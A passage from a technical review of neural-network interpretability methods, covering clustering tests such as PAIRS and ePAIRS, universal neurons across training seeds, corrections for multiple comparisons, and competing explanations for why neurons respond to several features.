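3. For each cell, find the k cells whose vectors make the smallest angles with its own, and average those angles. Take the median over all cells.
4. Do the same for 10,000 random populations of the same size, with every entry drawn from a normal distribution.
5. Compute PAIRS = (random median − real median) / random median.

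The index is zero if the cells are spread out like a random population and approaches one if they form tight clusters. It was between 0.67 and 0.70 for every k from 2 to 39, so the typical cell was about a third as far from its nearest neighbours as it would be in a random population.

A positive index can occur without clusters. The normal variables in step 4 have equal variance in all eight directions, but the first principal components usually have much more variance than the later ones. Unless the analyst rescales the components, the effective dimension described earlier is below eight, and the angles between neighbours are small even without clusters.

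A later version, ePAIRS, deals with this by giving the random population the same variance as the data in each direction. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* applies it to recordings from about 20,000 mouse neurons. One of its analyses describes each neuron by its weights on seven patterns of population activity. The neurons were not random mixtures by this test.

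The same paper describes a simpler check on two patterns at a time. If signs are ignored, each neuron's weights on the two patterns define an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Neurons that take part in only one pattern cluster near 0 or 90 degrees, while random mixtures spread evenly. For example, if the two patterns have equal variance, a third of random neurons lie within 15 degrees of 0 or 90.

This check matters because neurons can be clustered without being specialised. If half the neurons in a layer responded equally to dogs and cars, and the other half equally to grass and sky, the layer would be strongly clustered even though every neuron in it would be mixed. PAIRS and ePAIRS can reject random mixing, but someone still has to look at what the clusters respond to.

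ePAIRS is closely related to the rotation control. Multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix of independent normal variables gives new response profiles that are themselves normally distributed, with the same pattern of variances as the originals (provided that the profiles have an average of zero across neurons). The random population in ePAIRS is therefore roughly what a rotated layer looks like. The tests differ mainly in what they measure afterwards: one measures the angles between profiles, and the other how well each profile matches a label.

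### Neurons shared across training seeds

A second trained network can also replace a list of concepts. If neurons in several networks trained from different random weights respond to the same inputs, their shared response is unlikely to be an accident of one network's starting weights.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

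To allow for the chance level of such a maximum, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after multiplying the activations in each layer of the other model by a random normal matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. The excess correlation is the difference between the two maxima, averaged over the four models:

excess = average of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated direction)

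A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 has an excess of 0.55 if rotated directions reach 0.20, but only 0.35 if they reach 0.40. In the second case, any directions would show much of the same agreement.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the first model met this threshold, just over 1%, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They say no principled threshold exists. The 0.5 cutoff is based on the size of the excess, not on statistical significance, so a neuron with an excess of 0.3 could still be far outside what chance produces.

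The universal neurons look more specialised than the rest. They are usually silent and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one rare feature. The other neurons' activations before the nonlinearity usually resemble a normal distribution, which is what a sum of many small contributions produces. Gurnee and colleagues measured the fraction of each neuron's variance that each of several hundred automatically generated labels accounted for. For a yes-or-no label, this is the squared correlation in the example above. Many universal neurons had clear roles, such as responding to one word. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found universal neurons that respond most strongly to the letter itself and second most strongly to words beginning with it.

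However, two networks could learn the same mixture of features, so a shared neuron need not be specialised. A neuron could also specialise in something that other networks spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found groups of universal neurons in one model that seemed to duplicate each other. One explanation they suggest is that these neurons share a common feature but mix it with different rare ones. The rare features would barely affect a correlation computed over all tokens.

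The network acquires a neuron for the letter whatever its random starting weights, though those weights can still affect which neuron it is.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows up this work with five GPT-2 Small models and 5 million tokens. It applies the same rotated baseline and cut-off of 0.5 to checkpoints saved during training, to show when neurons become universal and whether they remain so. It also compares the effect of switching off universal neurons with that of switching off others.

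### Accidental matches in a large search

Rotation alone does not correct for the number of comparisons. Scoring 256 units against 1,197 concepts, as Bau and colleagues did, produces 306,432 pairs. If no unit were related to any concept, an analyst who tested each pair separately and accepted p-values below 5% would still accept about 15,300 pairs. That is about 60 concepts per unit on average, and the analyst could easily find one among them that seemed to explain the unit. Even with a threshold of 0.1%, about 306 pairs would pass.

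The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for tables of random weights, would require a p-value below about one in six million for each pair. If the p-values come from shuffling, reaching that threshold would take at least about six million shuffles, because a test with B shuffles cannot produce a p-value smaller than 1/(B + 1).

The maximum statistic avoids the problem by testing the whole search at once.

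1. Compute the score of every neuron-concept pair.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, moving all the labels of one input together.
3. Compute every score again, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Accept the real pairs whose scores exceed 95% of the recorded maxima.

If all the labels are unrelated to the activations, the chance of accepting any pair is about 5%. The reasoning is the same as for the largest entry in a table of random weights, but it doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the scores. Moving all of an input's labels together preserves relationships between concepts, such as wheels usually appearing with cars.

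Neighbouring pixels and neighbouring words are not independent, so the analyst should shuffle whole images or documents rather than individual pixels or words. The scores of rare concepts also often vary more by chance than those of common ones, so a few rare concepts may set the threshold for everything else unless the analyst first rescales each score by its own spread under shuffling.

Another remedy is to choose the best concept for each unit using half the images, then score only the chosen pairs on the held-out half. For 256 units, this reduces the number of tests from 306,432 to 256. About 13 would still pass at the 5% level by chance, but a Bonferroni correction now requires only a p-value of 0.0002. The held-out scores are also a fairer measure of how strong each match is, since selection inflates the scores in the first half.

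Neither remedy replaces the rotation control. Shuffling tests only whether a neuron has any relation to a concept. In a layer that has learned to recognise dogs, a random mixture of neurons will usually have some relation to dogs too, so it will pass the shuffling test given enough images.

### Controls in recent work

Two papers on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, address the search problem. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, gave it records of hospital emergency visits and asked whether any of its neurons responded to single diagnostic codes. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother.

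They ranked all N neurons by their mutual information with a concept. A neuron's saliency is −log(p), where p is the fraction of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity s is the concept's share of its total saliency over C concepts. If the saliencies are independent and there is no real preference, the probability of a selectivity of at least s is

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

They multiply the smaller of the two p-values by 2NC to correct for testing two measures on NC pairs of a neuron and a concept. TabPFN had 12 layers of 192 neurons, so N is 2,304. With 20 concepts, for example, a neuron with half its saliency on one concept has a selectivity of 0.5 and a p-value of about two in a million. Multiplying by 92,160 raises the p-value to 0.18, which is not significant. The selectivity would have to reach about 0.53 to be significant.

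| Task | Saliency | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The table lists the most salient and selective pair for each of their four tasks. The last row shows why saliency by rank is weak evidence. Some neuron always ranks first for each concept, and it gets the maximum saliency of 7.74 even if its mutual information is tiny. Its p-value is at least 1/N, which the correction turns into 2C, well above one. Significance in practice therefore depends on selectivity alone, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the calculation assumes the scores are independent, although related diagnoses overlap.

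Their follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), removes that assumption. It uses normalised mutual information instead of ranks and estimates chance by shuffling. It applies the same shuffle to all concepts together and uses a maximum-statistic correction. The study tested the new 24-layer version of TabPFN on lists of 354, 282 and 24 concepts at three levels of detail, which gave about three million neuron-concept pairs. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. Neither paper compares the neurons with rotated directions, so the results do not show whether these neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons from the same layer.

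Work on image networks has moved towards testing neuron labels on new inputs. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) group the images that activate a neuron most strongly and propose concepts for each group. They then generate new images of these concepts and measure how often those images strongly activate the neuron. One neuron had two candidate labels, small round beards and curly dense coats. It responded strongly to 26% of the generated beards and 98% of the generated coats, so the first label probably reflected a coincidence in the original images.

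On a standard image-recognition network, their labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method, and 45% for Network Dissection. The generated images protect against accidental labels because they act as held-out data. But a high activation rate does not show that a neuron is specialised, since the neuron may respond just as often to other concepts. A rotated direction might also have an equally high rate for its own label.

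A match can also pass all of these controls and still be labelled with the wrong concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes to detect concepts, such as horses, from a layer's activations. They collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to detect images like those. Although these second probes were trained without examples of their concepts, they detected them with an average accuracy of 74% over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

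Most of the ordinary probes' success could therefore come from things that tend to accompany a concept, such as fields in pictures of horses. A neuron's high score for "horse" could have the same explanation. Neither shuffling the labels nor testing on held-out photographs from the same source would reveal this, because fields tend to appear with horses throughout that source. To separate the two, the analyst needs pictures of horses indoors and of fields without horses.

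## Why a neuron ends up with several features

Some neurons only appear to have several features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to represent different concepts may share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money arguably has one feature, the word. Crude scores can also exaggerate mixing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that are most active for each class of text and finds that the sets for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlap by more than 60%. Two sets picked at random would overlap by 30%, and the two kinds of review share most of their vocabulary, so the overlap is weak evidence that neurons combine unrelated features.

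A neuron may combine unrelated features for at least four reasons. The features may have started on the same neuron by chance, the network may have too few neurons to give each feature its own, some features may be much rarer than others, or training may have stopped before the features separated. Changing the network or its training should have different effects depending on the cause, though some of the expected effects are the same.

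### Features that start on the same neuron

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe incidental polysemanticity, in which a neuron comes to represent several features even though neurons are plentiful. At the start of training, each feature happens to align slightly better with one neuron than with the others. If training favours having few neurons active at once, this alignment strengthens until only that neuron represents the feature. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may happen to align best with the same neuron, which can then end up representing both.

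Suppose that each of n features picks one of m neurons at random. Any two features pick the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

| Neurons, for 100 features | Expected colliding pairs | Chance of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 61% |

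Even ten neurons per feature are far from enough to prevent collisions. That takes roughly n² neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* arrives at the same order of magnitude by a different route, since its proof that every feature has a starting neuron to itself assumes at least n² neurons. (Three features on one neuron count as three pairs, so the 50 pairs in the first row involve only about 26 neurons.)

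An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses a small model to show why training does not undo these collisions. The network encodes n features in m hidden neurons and then reconstructs them, using the same weights for both steps. Each training input contains exactly one feature. If Wi is the list of feature i's weights on the m neurons, the loss is

Σi [ (1 − ‖Wi‖²)² + Σj≠i ReLU(Wi · Wj)² + λ‖Wi‖₁ ]

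where ‖Wi‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss is low when each list has length close to one, when no two lists point in similar directions, and when the weights are small in total.

Training pushes the length of each feature's weight vector towards one, which makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty λ on total weight shrinks them all at the same rate. Leaving out a constant factor, a weight grows only if its absolute value exceeds λ/(1 − ‖Wi‖²). This threshold rises as the length approaches one, so the smaller weights shrink to zero until each feature has one neuron left.

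When two features have the same winning neuron, the signs of their weights determine whether both stay on it. If the signs match, Wi · Wj is positive, the loss penalises the overlap, and at least one of the two weights soon falls to zero. If the signs are opposite, Wi · Wj is negative, so the ReLU turns it into zero and nothing pushes the features apart. The neuron then represents one feature by positive activity and the other by negative activity. About half of all collisions have opposite signs, which leaves roughly n²/4m mixed neurons.

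The researchers trained this model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fairly closely followed n²/4m, where n is the number of features and m the number of neurons. This gives 64 mixed neurons for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. In a later discussion, Lecomte added that all the trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1. A mixed neuron in this model therefore has only two features, at equal strength, while the neurons in the workshop heatmap also align more weakly with many others.

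The model's hidden neurons have no nonlinearity, so they can store two features by sign, which an ordinary ReLU neuron could not do. The penalty λ is also uncommon in practice, though Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can produce incidental mixing too. One reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on the features never occurring together, and predicted that mixing would mostly disappear if they often did. The reply was that the result does depend on this, but that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data.

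If collisions are the cause, retraining from a different seed should change which features share a neuron, since any two given features collide with probability only 1/m. Idle neurons also suggest collisions, because a shortage of neurons would not explain them. When there are as many neurons as features and each feature has a single neuron, every neuron with two features leaves another with none.

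*Incidental polysemanticity* also proposes repairing a mixed neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then take over one feature. The paper does not test this. Success would not prove that the features came to share a neuron by chance, because the duplicate also gives the layer more capacity.

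### More features than neurons

A layer with fewer neurons than features cannot give each feature its own neuron. It can drop some features, or keep them all and let them overlap, which is called superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work out which features should share. They define the capacity of feature i as

Ci = (Wi · Wi)² / Σj (Wi · Wj)²

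where Wi is again the feature's list of weights on the neurons, and the sum includes i itself. The capacity is 1 if the list is perpendicular to every other feature's list, and smaller if it overlaps with some of them. Two features that share one neuron at equal strength have a capacity of 1/2 each. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than the number of neurons.

The best allocation gives capacity to whichever features reduce the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues solve for this allocation exactly in a network that has to compute v1x1² + v2x2² + …, where feature i has strength xi and importance vi. The network's neurons square their inputs, and the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis k, the average of xi⁴, which is high for features that are usually absent and occasionally strong.

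Let T be a cut-off that makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. When k is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, the rule is as follows.

| Importance of the feature | Capacity |
|---|---|
| T or more | 1, a dimension of its own |
| Between 2T/(k − 1) and T | Between 0 and 1, shared |
| 2T/(k − 1) or less | 0, dropped |

When k is 3 or less, there is no middle range. The network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, so no two features share a dimension.

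For example, in a network with three neurons and six features, each feature might be present in 10% of inputs, always with the same strength but with a random sign. Each feature's kurtosis is then 10. If all six are equally important, each gets a capacity of 1/2. If one feature's importance rises to about 1.9 times that of the other five, it gets its own dimension. If its importance falls to about 0.32 times theirs, the network drops it. Scherlis and colleagues found similar boundaries when they compared calculations of this kind with trained networks of the same size, and they report that the pattern holds for several other nonlinearities.

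However, this theory predicts which features overlap, but not which neurons are mixed. Rotating the layer does not change any feature's capacity, or the output of the squaring network, because that output is a sum of squares. The network could therefore give three features full capacity and still have three mixed neurons.

For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review by Shi, Li and colleagues, adopts a definition of superposition with two conditions, neither of which mentions neurons.

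1. Every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, meaning that their weight lists are not perpendicular.
2. A single decoder can recover the value of every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

The claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions is stronger. Supporting it requires counting the recoverable features and finding more of them than there are neurons. A list of neurons with several labels each does not establish this.

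A mixed neuron can easily fail the first condition. The 45-degree rotation described earlier mixes two specialised neurons but leaves the features' weight lists perpendicular. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get mixed neurons without superposition. The other two are features that the network represents nonlinearly and compositional representations that do not consist of separate features.

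The second condition depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues describe a single neuron whose activity is f1 − f2, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A decoder that reads positive activity as feature 1 and negative activity as feature 2 is wrong only when both are present. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore miss features that the neuron stores quite accurately.

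This arrangement is the same as a chance collision with opposite signs. Such a collision can satisfy both conditions even in a layer with many idle neurons, so meeting the definition of superposition does not show that the layer lacked room. Shi and colleagues note that the definition can hold for a set with no more features than the layer has neurons.

Widening the layer is a more direct test of shortage. If shortage is the only cause, mixing should disappear once there are as many neurons as features. There is some evidence that widening helps. Shi and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On logic tasks, this lowered the scores for mixing and raised accuracy, especially where neurons had carried many features. But the extra neurons would also have made chance collisions rarer,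 so the improvement doesn't show whether shortage or chance collisions caused the mixing.

### Unequal feature frequencies

In the model of Liao and colleagues, common features grow faster than rare ones, so a neuron that starts out favouring a rare feature can become mixed as a common one catches up.

Suppose a neuron's component along a rare feature starts at 3 and its component along a common feature starts at 1. Suppose also that each period of training doubles the rare component and quadruples the common one.

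| Periods of training | Rare component | Common component | Rare feature's share of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 36% |
| 3 | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The neuron starts with a clear preference for the rare feature, becomes mixed, and then develops a clear preference for the common one. If the components stop growing around the mixed period, the neuron stays mixed.

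Liao and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds how many features each trained neuron can learn and how many neurons specialise in each feature. When features differ more in frequency, the theorem allows each neuron to learn more features and guarantees fewer specialised neurons per feature. These are bounds, so they do not show that real neurons mix more features. The experiments described earlier, which count neurons aligned with a rare feature, do not measure mixing either. In two further experiments, Liao and colleagues raised the minority features' frequency parameter from 0.05 to 0.5, with 100 repetitions per setting. The network's outputs for related inputs became more similar, and a linear regression on those outputs made smaller errors. Rare features are harder to learn, so these results would be expected even if neurons did not mix features.

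The proposed remedy is a form of pruning. At each step, the training program switches off the fraction of neurons with the smallest weights, computes the loss without them, and then updates all the weights, including those of the neurons it switched off. Neurons that specialise in rare features tend to have small weights, so the program switches them off more often. Inputs with rare features then produce a larger loss and have more influence on the next update.

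Liao and colleagues prove that, under pruning, the final strength of a rare feature no longer depends on how rare it is. The guaranteed number of neurons specialised in it rises to the order of m/d for m neurons and d features, as in their theorem for balanced data. The proof assumes that the program prunes only neurons aligned with the rare feature, and that all the other features have similar strength.

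They tested pruning on long-tailed versions of three standard image collections, in which some classes have many more images than others. The imbalance ratio is the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. After training each network, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth.

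| Data | Imbalance ratio | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Gap without pruning | Gap with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 1 | 90.93% | 91.52% | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR10-LT | 10 | 79.25% | 84.92% | 3.42 | 2.99 |
| CIFAR10-LT | 50 | 75.58% | 83.60% | 3.92 | 3.35 |
| CIFAR10-LT | 100 | 74.24% | 81.31% | 5.69 | 5.62 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 10 | 51.21% | 56.33% | 2.45 | 1.37 |
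| CIFAR100-LT | 50 | 49.32% | 56.12% | 4.95 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 100 | 47.12% | 54.93% | 7.11 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 63.21% | 65.12% | 8.47 | 7.21 |

Pruning clearly improves accuracy on unbalanced data. On CIFAR10-LT, it adds 0.6 points when the classes are balanced and 7.1 points at an imbalance ratio of 100. It is less clear that pruning works by rescuing rare features. At a ratio of 100, the gap between common and rare classes on CIFAR10-LT falls only from 5.69 to 5.62, so both gained about equally. The explanation fits the CIFAR100-LT results better, where the gap falls from 7.11 to 4.38.

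Some of the damage at high ratios may come from having fewer images in total, rather than from imbalance. Researchers usually make long-tailed collections by discarding images from the rarer classes, which shrinks the whole collection. That could explain why accuracy on CIFAR10-LT falls by almost 17 points between ratios of 1 and 100, while the gap between common and rare classes grows by only about four.

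More importantly for the question of mixing, these experiments measure accuracy, not the number of specialised neurons. A linear classifier can combine neurons freely, so it may do as well with mixed neurons as with specialised ones. Zhou and colleagues' rotation likewise barely reduced accuracy. A class is also not a feature, and a rare class may consist mostly of common features.

The better test is to equalise the feature frequencies, keep the total number of examples fixed, and count the specialised neurons before and after. This is easy with artificial data. If unequal frequency causes the mixing, more neurons should specialise in the features that used to be rare.

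### Training that stops too early

A neuron can also be mixed because training stopped early. In the first stage of training that Liao and colleagues describe, a neuron's feature components grow while the rest of its weight vector stays nearly fixed. If training stopped at the end of that stage, each neuron would still have roughly the random mixture of equally frequent features it started with, and a layer with nine features would have an average top share of about 0.40.

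*Incidental polysemanticity* estimates how long separation takes in its small model. Ignoring constant factors and interference between features, the number of neurons on which a feature still has weight falls as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ. Training for a tenth of that time would leave each feature spread over about 100 neurons. In a large layer with as many features as neurons, the average neuron would then carry about 100 features.

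Liao and colleagues' theorem does not give a usable estimate of this kind. Its formulas leave out constant factors, and with 500 inputs and nine features, the expression for the end of the first stage is about 150 times larger than the one for convergence.

The network in the workshop heatmap may not have converged. According to the theorem, a converged neuron has almost all its squared length in the feature subspace, so its squared cosines should add up to nearly one. The printed row sums average 0.61, not far above the 0.5 that marks the end of the first stage. If the entries are absolute cosines rather than squared ones, the sums of squares are even lower. However, the theorem holds for very large numbers of features, and noise might keep the row sums of a small network below one however long it trains.

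Continuing the training would help settle this. If the neurons were unfinished, both the row sums and the top shares should rise. If the row sums rise while the top shares stay at about 0.40, the mixing has some other cause. Measuring several checkpoints would also help, because mixing can appear during training too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* cites 2025 work by Wu and colleagues that tracked mixing as it emerged.

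### Telling the causes apart

The table gives the prediction for each cause acting alone. The first experiment on collisions varied the width, but most of the other predictions follow from theory. Nobody seems to have tested all four changes on one network.

| Cause | Widen the layer | Change the seed | Balance the data | Train longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance collision | Mixed neurons decline as 1/m, well past one neuron per feature | Different features share | Little change | No change |
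| Too few neurons | Mixing ends at about one neuron per feature | Features of middling importance share each time, perhaps with new partners | Mixing continues and may spread | No change |
| Unequal frequency | Specialised neurons increase in number, but their fraction stays about the same | Rare features suffer each time | More neurons specialise in formerly rare features | No change, or common features take over |
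| Training stopped early | Little change | Different mixtures, similar amount of mixing | Little change | Top shares rise |

Widening a network reduces mixing whether the cause is chance collision or shortage, so testing a single wider network cannot show which is responsible. Comparing several widths can, if the number of features is known. For 100 features, the collision formula n²/4m gives about 25 mixed neurons at a width of 100, 12 at 200 and 6 at 400, whereas shortage would produce none at any of these widths. Below 100 neurons, both causes produce mixing, so the comparison is of little use.

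It also matters whether a study reports the number of mixed neurons or their fraction. In the collision model, each feature ends up on a single neuron, so extra neurons stay unused. In Liao and colleagues' model, many neurons can specialise in the same feature, and a wider layer has more specialised neurons and more mixed ones even though the learning is unchanged.

Balancing the data helps distinguish unequal frequency from shortage as the cause of sharing, because the two explanations predict opposite effects. In the example with six features and three neurons, a feature twice as important as the others gets its own dimension. If it was more important because it appeared more often, balancing the data would leave all six features sharing dimensions.

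A new seed is the least decisive of the four changes, because it would produce different combinations of features under chance collision, after early stopping, and possibly under shortage. It is more useful for finding which features tend to share neurons. If the same rare features appear in mixed neurons in run after run, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Training longer is easy to set up, since it only requires a saved checkpoint, but if nothing changes, the other three causes remain possible.

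The causes can act together. In a narrow layer, the shortage of neurons may determine how many features have to share, while the starting weights determine which features share a neuron. Unequal frequency and early stopping combine in the example of the neuron that started with components of 3 and 1, which is mixed only if training stops at certain points.

Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much shortage and its rival explanations each contribute to mixing in trained networks, and *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final weights alone could ever reveal these contributions. The number of features in a language model is also unknown, so we can't predict the width at which a shortage should end. An experimenter could still train the model at several widths and measure how mixing declines as width increases. A sharp drop at some width would suggest a shortage,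 while a steady decline in proportion to 1/m would suggest collisions.
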